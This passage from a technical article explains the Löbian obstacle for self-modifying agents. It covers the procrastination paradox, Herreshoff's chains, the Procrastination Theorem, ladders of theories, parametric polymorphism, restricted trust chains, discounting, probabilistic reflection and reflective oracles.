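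The argument uses trust only about the statement 0 = 1, so it also applies to chains in which each theory asserts only that the next is consistent. Łełyk and Walsh credit the logicians Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay with the general result that no program can list consistent theories extending PA such that PA proves the single statement that every theory on the list proves the next one consistent.

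### Herreshoff's repair

This result leaves a loophole. Each T(n) could prove that T(n+1) is consistent without PA being able to prove that they all do. Herreshoff used the loophole by attaching a condition to the trust:

T(n) trusts T(n+1) only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF.

ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and mathematicians generally take it to be consistent. If they are right, no number encodes a contradiction in ZF. For any particular number, such as 7, PA can prove that it doesn't encode one by decoding the number and checking the result. So T(7) trusts T(8), and likewise at every other place. But the statement that no number encodes a contradiction in ZF is the statement that ZF is consistent, and PA can't prove that. So PA can't carry out step 1 for all n at once, and the argument for inconsistency fails.

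In Łełyk and Walsh's version of the chain, T(n) trusts the next theory only if no number up to n encodes a contradiction in ZF. ZF is used only to supply a condition that PA can check at each number but can't prove for all of them, and is unrelated to the agent's task. The logician Albert Visser had already described a chain with the same properties in 1988. According to Łełyk and Walsh, such chains generally depend on self-reference or other ad hoc tricks, and it may be impossible to build one from natural theories alone.

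The proof that the repaired chain is consistent works in ZF and starts by supposing that ZF is inconsistent. Let N be the smallest number that encodes a contradiction. The condition fails at N, so T(N) adds nothing to PA. T(N−1) is then PA plus trust in PA, T(N−2) is PA plus trust in T(N−1), and so on back to T(0). ZF proves that PA is sound, and trusting a sound theory adds only true axioms, so T(0) is sound and therefore consistent. ZF thus proves that if ZF is inconsistent, T(0) is consistent, or equivalently, that if T(0) is inconsistent, ZF is consistent.

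The next step takes place outside ZF. If T(0) were inconsistent, ZF could prove that it was, because the derivation of a contradiction is a finite text that can be checked. ZF could then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem is possible only if ZF is inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T(0) is too, and so are the later theories, which prove nothing that T(0) doesn't.

### A chain that predicts its own end

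The repaired theories are consistent but not sound. Suppose we add the axiom "ZF is consistent" to every theory in the chain. The condition on trust now provably holds at every number, so the repaired chain behaves like the plain one. Each enlarged theory trusts the next, because if T(n+1) with the new axiom proves φ, then T(n+1) alone proves "if ZF is consistent, then φ". The four steps above then produce a contradiction. A theory that becomes inconsistent when we add a statement must already prove that statement's negation, so every T(n) proves that ZF is inconsistent.

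An agent that reasons in T(0) therefore expects a contradiction in ZF at some number N. It also expects the chain of trust to end there, because T(N) would be plain PA, with no trust in T(N+1). It can check that N is not 0, and an agent that reasons in T(1,000) can check that N is greater than 1,000. So each agent believes that the chain will end at some point after its own turn, but if ZF is consistent, the chain never ends.

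Herreshoff's chain complicates the idea that the procrastination paradox only lacks a base case. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* argues that someone will press the button if the relation between agents and their successors is well-founded, meaning it can't descend forever. A counter that shrinks at each step provides such a relation. The agents in Herreshoff's chain believe they have one, since T(0) proves that N exists and that N − n, the number of steps left at step n, falls by 1 at each step. They would pass any test that asked them to prove that a base case exists, even though none does.

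### The Procrastination Theorem

Perhaps a cleverer condition than Herreshoff's would give an endless chain of theories that are all sound. Yudkowsky's 2013 workshop note reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that rules this out, and calls it the Procrastination Theorem:

if T(0), T(1), T(2) and so on all extend PA, and each proves that the next is sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models.

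A theory here "proves that the next is sound" if it proves every instance of the trust schema for the next theory. If a theory has only nonstandard models, at least one of its axioms is false of the ordinary numbers.

The theorem has a short proof, which uses one statement for each place in the chain:

φ(i): some later theory T(j), with j > i, does not prove φ(j).

These statements come from the diagonal lemma, as did the self-referring sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem. To interpret them in terms of the button, suppose agent i waits if T(i) proves φ(i) and presses otherwise. Then "T(j) does not prove φ(j)" means that agent j presses, and φ(i) means that some agent after i will press. The argument below takes place inside T(i).

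| In the theory T(i) | In the button story |
|---|---|
| 1. Suppose φ(i) is false. | Suppose nobody after agent i ever presses. |
| 2. Then every later theory T(j) proves φ(j). In particular, T(i+1) proves φ(i+1). | Then every later agent waits. In particular, agent i+1 waits, because it has a proof that someone after it will press. |
| 3. T(i) trusts T(i+1), so φ(i+1) is true. | Agent i trusts that proof, so someone after agent i+1 will press. |
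| 4. So some T(j) with j > i+1 does not prove φ(j), which contradicts line 2. | That person also comes after agent i, which contradicts line 1. |
| 5. Therefore φ(i) is true. | Therefore someone after agent i will press, and agent i may wait. |

The argument works for every i, so every T(i) proves φ(i) and every agent waits. But φ(i) is true only if some later theory T(j) fails to prove φ(j), and none fails. So every φ(i) is false, and every theory in the chain proves a falsehood.

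If the theories are consistent, they have models, and φ(i) is true in any model of T(i), so somebody in such a model presses the button. This must happen at one of the model's extra, nonstandard elements, because for each ordinary step, PA can prove that the agent waits.

Line 3 uses trust only for the single statement φ(i+1), so restricting the schema to claims about the button would not stop the theories from proving falsehoods. There is also no original mistake to correct, because each false trust axiom is explained by the next one. The trust axiom in T(0) is false because T(1) proves the false statement φ(1), T(1) proves φ(1) only because its own trust axiom about T(2) is false, and so on along the chain.

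### The likeness to Yablo's paradox

The proof closely resembles a puzzle that the philosopher Stephen Yablo published in 1993. The puzzle involves an endless list of sentences, each of which says that all the later ones are untrue. If the first sentence is true, then all the others are untrue, including the second. But then every sentence after the second is untrue, which is what the second sentence says, so the second is true. The first sentence therefore can't be true, and the same reasoning applies to every other sentence on the list. But if they are all untrue, then every sentence after the first is untrue, so the first is true.

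The puzzle also works if each sentence says that *some* later one is untrue. This version is the list of statements φ(i) with "has no proof in its theory" replaced by "is untrue". The five lines of the table then show that every sentence is true, which makes every sentence false. This is a contradiction, whereas the original φ(i) lead only to a proof of a falsehood, because a theory can prove a statement that isn't true.

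The usual remedy for paradoxes of truth, due to Russell and Tarski, is to sort sentences into levels and let each one refer only to sentences at lower levels. Forster observes that Yablo's list follows this rule if sentence i is assigned to level −i. The paradox arises anyway, and Forster looks for the cause in the lack of a lowest level. An endless chain of theories follows the same rule and fails in the same way, since each theory trusts only a weaker one and there is no weakest theory.

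The result depends on the trust between theories. Each T(i) in the chain can prove φ(i) because it may rely on the next theory's proofs. *Yablo's Paradox And Arithmetical Incompleteness* (2011) studies Yablo sentences in arithmetic, with provability in one fixed theory in place of truth. Two kinds are undecidable like Gödel's sentence, meaning the theory can neither prove nor refute them. A third kind, modelled on Henkin's sentence "I am provable", has a proof by Löb's theorem.

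### Describing the chain from inside

Yudkowsky's statement of the theorem leaves out a condition that the proof needs. φ(i) refers to all the later theories at once, so arithmetic must have a formula for "T(j) proves φ(j)" in which j is a variable. Separate descriptions of T(1), T(2) and so on would not be enough, because a finite formula couldn't include them all. T(i) must also be able to identify the theory it trusts as the one at place i+1, or line 3 would not follow from line 2.

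These conditions hold if a program can list the theories, because PA can describe any program and prove that it produces each of its outputs. The proof would not apply to an endless chain that no formula could describe, but agents could hardly use such a chain. Each agent has to write its successor's verifier, which includes the successor's axioms. If each agent's program produces the next agent's program, then running the programs in sequence produces the list of theories.

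### How much trust an endless chain can carry

The theorem concerns chains in which each theory trusts everything the next one proves. A chain might avoid proving falsehoods if each theory trusted only some of what the next one proves. Logicians sort statements about numbers by the quantifiers they begin with, and this classification can be used to measure how limited the trust must be.

- A Σ₁ statement says that some number passes a test that a program can carry out, as in "this program will stop".
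- A Π₁ statement says that every number passes such a test. Goldbach's conjecture is an example.
- A Σ₂ statement has the form "for some m, for every k", as in "from some day on, the machine will never fail again".
- A Π₂ statement has the form "for every m, for some k", as in "every message will eventually get an answer".

Higher levels add further quantifier alternations. Łełyk and Walsh call a theory n-consistent if it stays consistent when we add all true Πₙ statements to it. For theories with enough arithmetic, this is equivalent to every Σₙ statement the theory proves being true, and also to every Πₙ₊₁ statement it proves being true. 0-consistency is ordinary consistency. If a 1-consistent theory proves that a program will stop, the program does stop. The theories in Herreshoff's chain are not 1-consistent, because they prove that a search for a contradiction in ZF will stop.

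Suppose now that a program lists the theories, and that each one is n-consistent and proves that the next one is n-consistent. Such chains exist for n = 0. Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay found one whose theories are all sound, and Fallenstein built another, for use by agents, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*. In a paper published in 2021, Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh proved that such chains also exist for n = 1, but that none exists for n = 2.

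The button argument shows why the limit falls at 2. "T(j) does not prove φ(j)" means that no number encodes a proof of φ(j) in T(j), so it is a Π₁ statement. Putting "for some later j" in front gives φ(i), which is a Σ₂ statement. If T(i) proves that T(i+1) is 2-consistent, it can trust T(i+1) about φ(i+1), which justifies line 3 of the table. T(i) then proves a false Σ₂ statement, so it isn't 2-consistent. If T(i) proves only that T(i+1) is 1-consistent, it can't trust T(i+1) about φ(i+1), and the argument stops at line 2.

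The logicians Montalbán and Shavrukov independently asked whether a list too complicated for any program to produce could get past this limit. Łełyk and Walsh show that the answer depends on how each theory refers to the next. One way is to use a formula that defines which statements are axioms of which theory. With such a formula, there is a 2-consistent chain with a Π₁ description, which is barely more complicated than a list that a program could print. A program could eventually rule out any statement that is not an axiom, but it could not confirm all those that are.

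The other way is to use a formula that picks out, for each place in the chain, a program that prints the axioms of the theory there. T(n) then has to prove that whatever program the formula picks out for place n+1 prints a 2-consistent theory. This is harder to arrange, and here a Π₂ description works while no Σ₂ description does. T(n) might instead vouch for the actual program without going through the formula. The paper's summary rules out Σ₂ descriptions in this case too, provided that each theory proves that the formula picks out some program for the next place. (The theorem as stated covers only Σ₁ descriptions, although its proof uses the wider class.)

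These more complicated chains answer the logicians' question, but they don't help an agent that has to write down its successor's axioms. For such an agent, the trust in an endless chain has to be weaker than trust in 2-consistency.

### Why consistency is too weak a test

In Herreshoff's chain, the agents in the button problem can fail even though all their theories are consistent, so inconsistency doesn't explain the failure, as it could when the agent used a theory with the trust schema for itself. Agent n checks proofs in T(n), with pressing the button as its fallback. The earlier proof that waiting is as good as pressing still works, with T(n)'s trust in T(n+1) replacing self-trust, as long as the suggester includes a check that n does not encode a contradiction in ZF. If the suggester offers such a proof at every step, every verifier accepts it and no agent ever presses the button.

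These agents would still handle the two registers safely. PA proves that writing 3 and 5 is worse than leaving the registers alone, so a consistent theory that extends PA can't also prove that writing them is at least as good. More generally, every Π₁ statement that such a theory proves is true, a fact that Łełyk and Walsh use in their proofs. Suppose a program can simulate the world, and the theory proves that the registers will never hold 3 and 5. Then they never will, because if they did, the simulation would reach that step, and the theory could prove that this happened and contradict itself.

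A promise that something will eventually happen has no such protection, because no single step can refute it. Builders who want a task done at some unspecified time therefore need to know that their agent's theory is at least 1-consistent, and a goal such as "from some day on, the machine never fails" requires 2-consistency. The chain itself can't give them this assurance, because each theory's trust axioms depend entirely on the soundness of the next theory.

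## Forms of trust that stay sound

If every agent in the chain uses a sound theory and has pressing as its fallback, one of them presses the button. If none did, waiting would be worth 0, but at every step a verifier would have accepted a proof that waiting is worth at least 1. A sound theory cannot prove this, because it is false. An agent that reasons in plain ZFC gets this protection, but it also refuses harmless rewrites. The difficulty is adding enough trust for the agent to accept them without adding a false axiom. Researchers found several ways to do this between 2012 and 2014, each with a different drawback.

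### A ladder of theories

The simplest way to keep trust sound, which Fallenstein and Soares take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, is to number the theories from the bottom up. T(0) is ZFC, and T(n+1) is T(n) plus the trust schema for T(n). An agent that uses T(7) can approve a successor that uses T(6), because T(7) includes the trust schema for T(6), which the proof of the target theorem needs. That successor can approve one that uses T(5), and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent is using ZFC and faces the Löbian obstacle again.

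All the theories on the ladder are sound if a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which is a common assumption in set theory. Such a cardinal is an infinite number so large that ZFC can't prove there is one. The sets below it form a model of ZFC that contains only the ordinary natural numbers. Whatever ZFC proves is true in this model, so the trust axioms of T(1) are true in it. Whatever T(1) proves is then true in it too, and the same argument applies to each theory further up the ladder.

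In the button problem, the agent with T(7) may wait and leave the choice to an agent with T(6), which may wait in turn. The agent at the bottom of the ladder, which has ZFC, presses the button. The ladder therefore guarantees an end to the delays, as the shrinking counter does, except that the ladder is part of the theory.

An agent loses some mathematical strength with each rewrite. T(7) proves that T(6) is consistent, which T(6) can't prove about itself. Only the older agent can therefore prove that a program searching for a contradiction in T(6) will run forever. This loss is small for outside work, because the agent at the bottom still has all of ZFC, which is more than enough for registers and buttons, and a better suggester could easily make up the difference. But the agent at the bottom can no longer approve another agent like itself.

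A longer ladder postpones this, but even an infinite one doesn't avoid it. The ordinals continue past the counting numbers with ω, then ω + 1, and so on. T(ω) contains everything in every T(n) with n finite, so an agent that uses it can trust each T(n) and give its successor T(1,000) or T(1,000,000). But it has to choose some finite number, and from then on the ladder is finite. Starting at T(ω+1) adds one rewrite before this choice. An infinite ordinal lets the agent decide later how many rewrites it will need, but no starting point allows endless rewrites, because any descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

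The limit matters little in practice, because writing down the number 10¹⁰⁰ takes little memory and no physical agent will rewrite itself that often. Fallenstein and Soares still found the ladder unsatisfactory, with good theoretical reason. The aim was to explain how an agent could justify trusting its equal, and the ladder only justifies trust in something weaker.

### A step counter with an unknown value

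In 2012 Fallenstein proposed a trick that lets every agent use the same theory. The post *How to cheat Löb's theorem* adds one symbol to the language of arithmetic, written here as κ. It stands for a natural number, but no axiom fixes which one. Call the theory P. It consists of PA and, for every formula φ, the axiom

for every x, if κ > 0 and P proves φ(x), then φ⁻(x),

where φ⁻ is φ with κ − 1 in place of κ. For example, suppose P proves that the registers are safe for the next κ steps. If κ is above 0, the axiom lets an agent conclude that they are safe for the next κ − 1 steps. Fallenstein called the trick parametric polymorphism, after the programmers' term for code that works in the same way on any type of data. A proof in P likewise works whatever number κ stands for.

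P refers to itself, so its soundness needs an argument. Fallenstein's first argument contained a mistake. The corrected version proves by induction that the axioms are true for every value of κ.

1. Let κ be 0. The condition κ > 0 is false, so the trust axioms claim nothing and are true.
2. Suppose that all the axioms, and therefore all the theorems, are true when κ is n. Now let κ be n + 1. If P proves φ, then φ is true when κ is n. But κ − 1 is now n, so φ⁻ is true, as the trust axiom claims.

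One reader asked why Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The statement 0 = 1 contains no κ, so replacing κ by κ − 1 leaves it unchanged, and P seems to trust itself about it. But for this statement, the axiom amounts to "if κ > 0, then P is consistent", and P can't prove κ > 0 because its axioms are all true when κ is 0.

The trick depends on leaving the value of κ unspecified. If we added the axiom κ = 12, the enlarged theory would prove that P is consistent. This is harmless, since the enlarged theory isn't P, but the axiom would also bring back the ladder, in which an agent with κ = 12 could trust a successor with κ = 11, and so on down to 0.

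Fallenstein applied the theory to a toy agent whose "unreliable heuristics module", a suggester by another name, proposes programs to replace it. The agent follows this rule:

accept the program p only if P proves "p is safe for the next κ steps".

A theorem of P is true for every value of κ, so an accepted program is safe for any number of steps, and therefore forever. The agent can also approve an exact copy of itself by reasoning in P about two cases. If κ is 0, there are no steps in which the copy could do harm. If κ is above 0, any program the copy accepts has a proof in P that it is safe for κ steps, so by the trust schema it is safe for κ − 1. The step in which the copy hands over control brings the total to κ safe steps. The agent can thus rewrite itself any number of times without moving to a weaker theory.

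To apply this rule to the button, we give the goal a deadline, so that it requires someone to press the button now or within the next κ steps. Pressing now meets the deadline for every value of κ. Suppose the suggester proposes waiting. If κ is above 0, the usual argument for waiting works. The next agent either presses or has a proof that its own plan meets the deadline. By the trust schema, someone then presses within κ − 1 steps of the next agent's turn, which is within κ steps of now. But if κ is 0, waiting misses the deadline. Since the theorems of P are true when κ is 0, P can't prove that waiting meets the deadline. The verifier therefore rejects the proposal, and the agent presses now.

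A goal with no deadline leads to the same behaviour. The argument for waiting then proves only that "if κ > 0, someone will press the button", and the agent can't remove the condition κ > 0.

The agent is more cautious than it needs to be. With the deadline at κ, it refuses to wait even one step for a simple timer that is certain to press the button. It also can't justify a job that takes three steps, because κ might be 0. The builders can loosen the deadline to κ + 3 steps, which permits the timer if it goes off within three steps. The agent still can't leave the button press to a copy of itself, because it has to cover the case where κ is 0, and the trust schema provides no guarantee in that case.

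Fallenstein presented the trick as an idea worth exploring rather than a solution to the whole problem. Wei Dai, who had proposed a rival approach using programs that refer to their own code, asked for a problem that the trick could solve and his approach could not, but Fallenstein had no example.

The beliefs it requires are also odd. The agent can prove that its copy is safe for κ steps, but it can't prove that the copy is safe for ten steps whatever the suggester proposes. If it could, it would know that P contains no proof in favour of an obviously dangerous program, and therefore that P is consistent. The builders can see from outside P that the proof about κ covers ten steps and every other number, so they can conclude that the agent behaves safely, but the agent can't reason this way itself. As far as it knows, the κ steps might already be over, and it couldn't learn the value of κ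 by observing the world. People who trust arithmetic don't usually think that their trust may expire at an unknown moment.

### An endless chain that trusts only checkable claims

Fallenstein and Christiano found a different compromise at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. It uses an endless chain of theories and no unknown number, but each theory trusts the next about only one class of statements. T(n) consists of PA and the single axiom

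if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then T(n+1) is consistent.

The condition works as it does in Herreshoff's unsound chain, so every T(n) proves that T(n+1) is consistent. The proof that these theories are consistent, assuming that ZFC is, also follows Herreshoff's. But Herreshoff's theories are unsound because each falsely asserts that everything the next one proves is true. Fallenstein's assert only that the next theory is consistent. Since it is, the added axiom is true and T(n) is sound.

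Consistency may seem too little for an agent to rely on, but it is enough for Π₁ statements, which have the form "every number ℓ passes a test that a program can carry out". A consistent theory that extends PA proves no false statement of this kind, because PA can prove of any counterexample that it fails the test. T(n) can follow this reasoning itself. Because it also proves that T(n+1) is consistent, it can accept any Π₁ statement that T(n+1) proves. In the notation of Fallenstein and Soares, T(n) proves

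for every x, if T(n+1) proves "for every ℓ, ψ(x, ℓ)", then ψ(x, ℓ) holds for every ℓ,

provided that a program can decide ψ(x, ℓ) for any two numbers.

Fallenstein gives "do not destroy the world" as an example of a goal that qualifies. If a computer could in principle simulate the world, a program can check whether the world still exists at time ℓ, and the goal is that this check passes for every ℓ. "The registers never hold 3 and 5" also qualifies. An agent can hand such a goal to a successor, which can hand it to another, with no limit on the number of rewrites.

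"Someone will press the button some day" has the form "for some ℓ" instead, and a consistent theory can prove such a statement even when it is false. T(n+1) is sound, so it doesn't do this, but T(n) has only proved that T(n+1) is consistent. An agent considering waiting therefore can't rely on the next agent's proof that someone will press. Without another argument for waiting, it takes its fallback action and presses. It also wouldn't rewrite itself and leave its successor to press the button, so the Löbian obstacle remains for this goal.

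Computer scientists make the same distinction when they verify ordinary programs. They call a claim that nothing bad ever happens a safety property, and a claim that something good eventually happens a liveness property. The restricted chain handles safety properties, and it can handle some liveness properties if the builders set a deadline. A program can check the claim "someone presses the button by step 1,000", so agents that know the step number may trust each other about it. At step 999 the agent can leave the button to the next one, but at step 1,000 waiting would miss the deadline. A sound theory therefore cannot prove that waiting meets the goal, so the agent presses the button.

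The theories in this chain get weaker at every step in one sense, since T(n) proves that T(n+1) is consistent and T(n+1) does not. But logicians also measure the strength of a theory by an ordinal, which roughly records how far up the ordinals the theory can justify proofs by induction. T(n) proves everything that T(n+1) proves, so this ordinal can only fall or stay the same from one theory to the next. It can't keep falling forever, because ordinals have no endless descending sequences, which is also why every ladder here is finite. From some point on, all the agents' theories have the same strength by this measure. Fallenstein conjectured that the ordinal is the same as PA's from the start, but had not had time to check.

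### Discounting as a remedy

A suggester-verifier agent normally proves that its actions have at least as much expected utility as the fallback, not that they are safe. This comparison need not be a Π₁ statement. In the button problem, "waiting is worth at least 1" is true if and only if someone eventually presses the button, a kind of claim the restricted chain leaves out.

Fallenstein and Soares get around this by discounting. They divide utility by time, so that EU(o, a, t) is the expected utility, between 0 and 1, that the agent receives t steps from now if it observes o and does a. Each step has a weight γₜ, and the weights add up to a finite total c. The new target theorem is

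Σ γₜ · EU(o, a, t) ≥ Σ γₜ · EU(o, fb(o), t),

where both sums run over all future steps. No finite calculation covers an infinite sum, but we can break the comparison into finite ones. It is equivalent to the following claim about every pair of cut-off times M and N:

(discounted utility of a up to step M) + (total weight of all steps after M) ≥ (discounted utility of fb(o) up to step N).

The left side assumes that a goes perfectly after step M, and the right side assumes that the fallback earns nothing after step N. These assumptions favour a as much as possible, but their effect shrinks as M and N grow, because the weight of the remaining steps approaches 0. Every pair of cut-offs therefore passes the test exactly when a is at least as good as the fallback. One number ℓ can encode both cut-offs, so the target theorem now has the form "every ℓ passes a test", and T(n) can trust T(n+1) about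 it.

For the button, let the weights be ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and let pressing earn a single reward of 1 in the step when it happens. Pressing now, the fallback, is worth ½, while waiting one step and then pressing is worth ¼. A finite test can detect this difference. With N = 0, the fallback gets its full ½. With M = 0, waiting has earned nothing, but the remaining steps have a total weight of ½, so it passes. With M = 1, it has earned ¼ and the remaining weight is ¼, so it passes again. With M = 2, the remaining weight is only ⅛, so waiting gets ⅜, which is less than ½, and fails.

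Discounting also removes the circular equation behind the paradox, EU(wait) = EU(wait). With these weights, each delay halves the value of what follows, so the equation becomes

EU(wait) = ½ · EU(wait),

and the only solution is 0. An agent can calculate from its own code that waiting forever is worthless.

Discounting avoids the paradox by changing the goal. The original agent didn't care when someone pressed the button, but the new one values a press now twice as much as a press at the next step. No choice of weights can make the agent indifferent to timing, because equal positive weights on infinitely many steps have no finite total.

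The change can be mild, though. Suppose the weights fall by 1 per cent per step, and the fallback is a clumsy press, worth half as much as a careful one. The agent may then put off a careful press by up to 68 steps, because 0.99⁶⁸ is just above one half and 0.99⁶⁹ is just below it. Later agents make their own comparisons, but they can't extend the delay past this limit, because the first agent accepted a proof that waiting would be worthwhile, and in a sound theory that conclusion is true. Giving later steps less weight seems sensible for most tasks, since machines break down and people usually prefer to have a job done sooner.

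But the same weights apply to everything else the agent values. With weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, all the steps after the twentieth together count for less than a millionth of the total. The agent would accept a disaster that ruined all of them in return for a gain now of one millionth of the total. Slower discounting moves this point further away, but as long as the weights have a finite total, there is some time after which the rest of the future hardly matters. Such weights can't represent the view that it is much worse for a civilisation to die at any particular time, however late, than to last forever.

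Unlike the original design, the method also requires the utilities, the weights and their total to be rational numbers that a program could compute. Even so, Fallenstein and Soares call the restricted chain more promising than the ladder. They report that their proof for approving successors also works in the discounted case, but omit the details for lack of space. They consider finding a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

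### Theories that prove their own consistency

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to theories with enough arithmetic, so one could also try to avoid it by using a theory with less. An old method, which Stephen Kleene formalized, starts with any theory and adds the sentence "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from this theory together with this very sentence". The enlarged theory proves its own consistency, but it is usually inconsistent as a result, so most logicians have avoided the method.

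*A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard, 2011) describes theories weak enough for the recipe to work. Some of them guarantee that any two numbers have a sum, but not that they have a product. These theories can prove their own consistency only for a restricted method of proof that lacks modus ponens, the rule that leads from A and "if A, then B" to B. Others can prove their own consistency for ordinary deduction, but they lack even the axiom that every number has another number after it. Earlier results by several logicians imply that essentially no theory with that axiom can prove its own consistency for ordinary deduction.

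These theories can still prove all the Π₁ theorems of PA, if we write addition and multiplication as relations between three numbers. Those theorems include many safety claims an agent might want to prove. An agent with such a theory also wouldn't need an endless chain to believe that its successor's theory was consistent.

It would still need to get from consistency to trust. In Fallenstein's chain, this step relied on PA being able to prove, for each counterexample, that it fails the test. A theory without modus ponens, or without a guarantee that large numbers exist, may be unable to do this. Willard was studying logic rather than designing agents, and he stresses that every such way around Gödel's theorem has severe limits. He was motivated partly by the puzzle of how people could bring themselves to think at all without some faith in their own consistency.

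### Proofs and probabilities in later work

Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026) proposes requiring programs that can inspect and modify themselves to supply a proof with each modification, and argues that progress in program verification and language models makes this idea worth revisiting. If one fixed checker judges all the modifications, the system doesn't need any of the constructions above, because it checks each proof when it arrives. Trust becomes necessary again when a modification replaces the checker or builds another agent with its own checker.

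In the discussion of the Alignment Forum post *Seeking collaborators*, one participant reports having lost interest in the Löbian approach to trust, because results about probabilistic agents seem strong enough and use less suspicious-looking devices. The complaint has some force against the constructions above, because a search for contradictions in ZFC and a number that nobody may name have nothing to do with pressing a button. The other participant thought that several people should continue the work.

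*Tiling Without Omniscience* extends one of the probabilistic results, the theorem by Demski and his colleagues that an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. It finds that if the agent's judgement of its own future choice is wrong by at most ε, the agent never prefers a rewrite by more than ε. The error must stay within ε for every rewrite the agent might consider, since a rewrite can change what the agent later observes. For the obstacle to disappear, the error must also shrink to zero as the agent learns, which the argument doesn't guarantee.

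## The paradox in agents that reason with probabilities or oracles

People usually trust someone's judgement if they think it is very likely to be right, even without a proof, and an agent might treat its successor the same way. Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs, so it doesn't directly apply to an agent that is only very confident in its successor. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász wrote a draft paper that seemed to make such confidence possible.

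### Knowing one's own probabilities, almost

Christiano's idea was to give probabilities to the statements that a theory can neither prove nor refute, and to let the system refer to those probabilities in its own language. Let P(φ) be the probability the system gives to φ. P is coherent if it gives 1 to every logical truth and 0 to every contradiction, and if

P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ)

for all φ and ψ. As *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains, a coherent P behaves like a weighted mix of models, with P(φ) the total weight of the models in which φ holds.

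Ideally, the system would also know its own probabilities exactly, meaning it would be certain that P(φ) lies between a and b if and only if P(φ) does lie between them. No coherent P satisfies this condition, because of the sentence "The system assigns this sentence a probability below 1". If the system assigned it a probability below 1, the system would be certain of that and therefore of the sentence, so the probability would be 1. If the system assigned it probability 1, the system would be certain that the probability was below 1, so the probability would have to be below 1.

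The draft therefore keeps only one direction of the requirement. For all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The system must assign a probability of exactly 30% to the sentence "You assign me less than 30%". If it assigned more, it would be certain of having done so and would have to give the sentence 0. If it assigned less, it would be certain of that too and would have to give the sentence 1. But the system can't be certain that the probability is exactly 30%, because it would then know the sentence is false. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, it assigns about a 30% chance to its own figure being very slightly under 0.3 and a 70% chance to its being very slightly over. It is certain that the figure is above 0.2999 and below 0.30001.

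The mix of models shows how this is possible. In models that make up 30% of the mix by weight, the system's probability for the sentence is below 0.3 but above every number in the sequence 0.29, 0.299, 0.2999 and so on. No real number satisfies this, so these models must contain nonstandard numbers.

One reader suspected that the theorem was trivial, since a P that assigned every statement 0 or 1 seemed to satisfy it. That was true of the theorem as first stated, because of a typo, but the proof established a stronger result. P must assign exactly 50% to the sentence "You assign me less than 50%", so it can't assign only 0s and 1s.

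To prove that a suitable P exists, the draft starts from any coherent candidate and lists the true statements that place its probabilities within particular intervals. It then considers all the coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every statement on that list. By a fixed-point theorem, at least one candidate gives probability 1 to every statement on its own list. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences.

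The loophole has limits. The fixed-point theorem gives no way to compute P. P also can't assign probability 1 to the general statement that it satisfies the reflection principle, because that would lead to a contradiction. The announcement in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* warned that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone found a computable version and worked through a case of an agent using it to modify itself.

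### Certainty without a press

The button problem defeats this system too, as Fallenstein and Soares report from a 2014 note by Fallenstein, *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*.

The definition of coherence allows this failure. A coherent P can give probability 1 to "someone will press the button" and probability 0 to a press at each step that anyone could name. In every model in the mix, the press then happens at a nonstandard step. Ordinary probability theory rules this out, because the probabilities of an endless list of separate events must add up to the probability that one of them happens, and zeros add up to zero. But coherence, as defined here, only constrains finite combinations of statements. So replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't by itself prevent an agent from wrongly concluding that the button will eventually be pressed.

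### Oracles that randomise

A related device, which comes from a problem in game theory, makes the failure easier to follow step by step because it deals with programs instead of models. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code. If each could predict the other perfectly, no pair of choices would be stable, because the loser would always switch. If each runs the other's code, neither program finishes.

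*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gets around this by letting programs flip coins and consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program could settle alone. The questions have the form "Is the probability that program M returns 1 greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way, at random.

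A program could ask the oracle whether the program will return 1 with probability above ½, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Either definite answer would be wrong, because the program would return 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. But the oracle can answer at random, saying yes half the time. The program then returns 1 with probability exactly ½, in which case either answer is acceptable. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle answers all such questions consistently, provided the programs being asked about are certain to halt and return 0 or 1.

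An agent with two actions can use the oracle to choose the better one. It describes a program E that returns 1 with probability

½ · (1 + expected utility of action 1 − expected utility of action 0).

This is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent asks the oracle about E and ½, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. When several such agents play a game, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by switching alone. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of a game has an oracle that produces it.

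Many games have more than one equilibrium, and nothing in the definition of the oracle selects a good one. Suppose two agents each earn 1 if both choose left, ½ if both choose right, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing left is consistent with one oracle, but both choosing right is consistent with another, because neither agent can earn more by switching alone.

### Which outcomes the oracle allows

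Taylor applied these oracles to the button. Each agent in an endless series earns 1 if it or a later agent presses, and 0 otherwise. Let aᵢ be the probability that agent i presses, and bᵢ the oracle's probability that agent i or a later agent presses. Pressing is worth 1 to agent i, and waiting is worth bᵢ₊₁. With pressing as action 1, the program E returns 1 with probability 1 − ½bᵢ₊₁. If bᵢ₊₁ is 0.9, this probability is 0.55, so the agent must press. If bᵢ₊₁ is 1, the probability is exactly ½, so the agent may press or wait.

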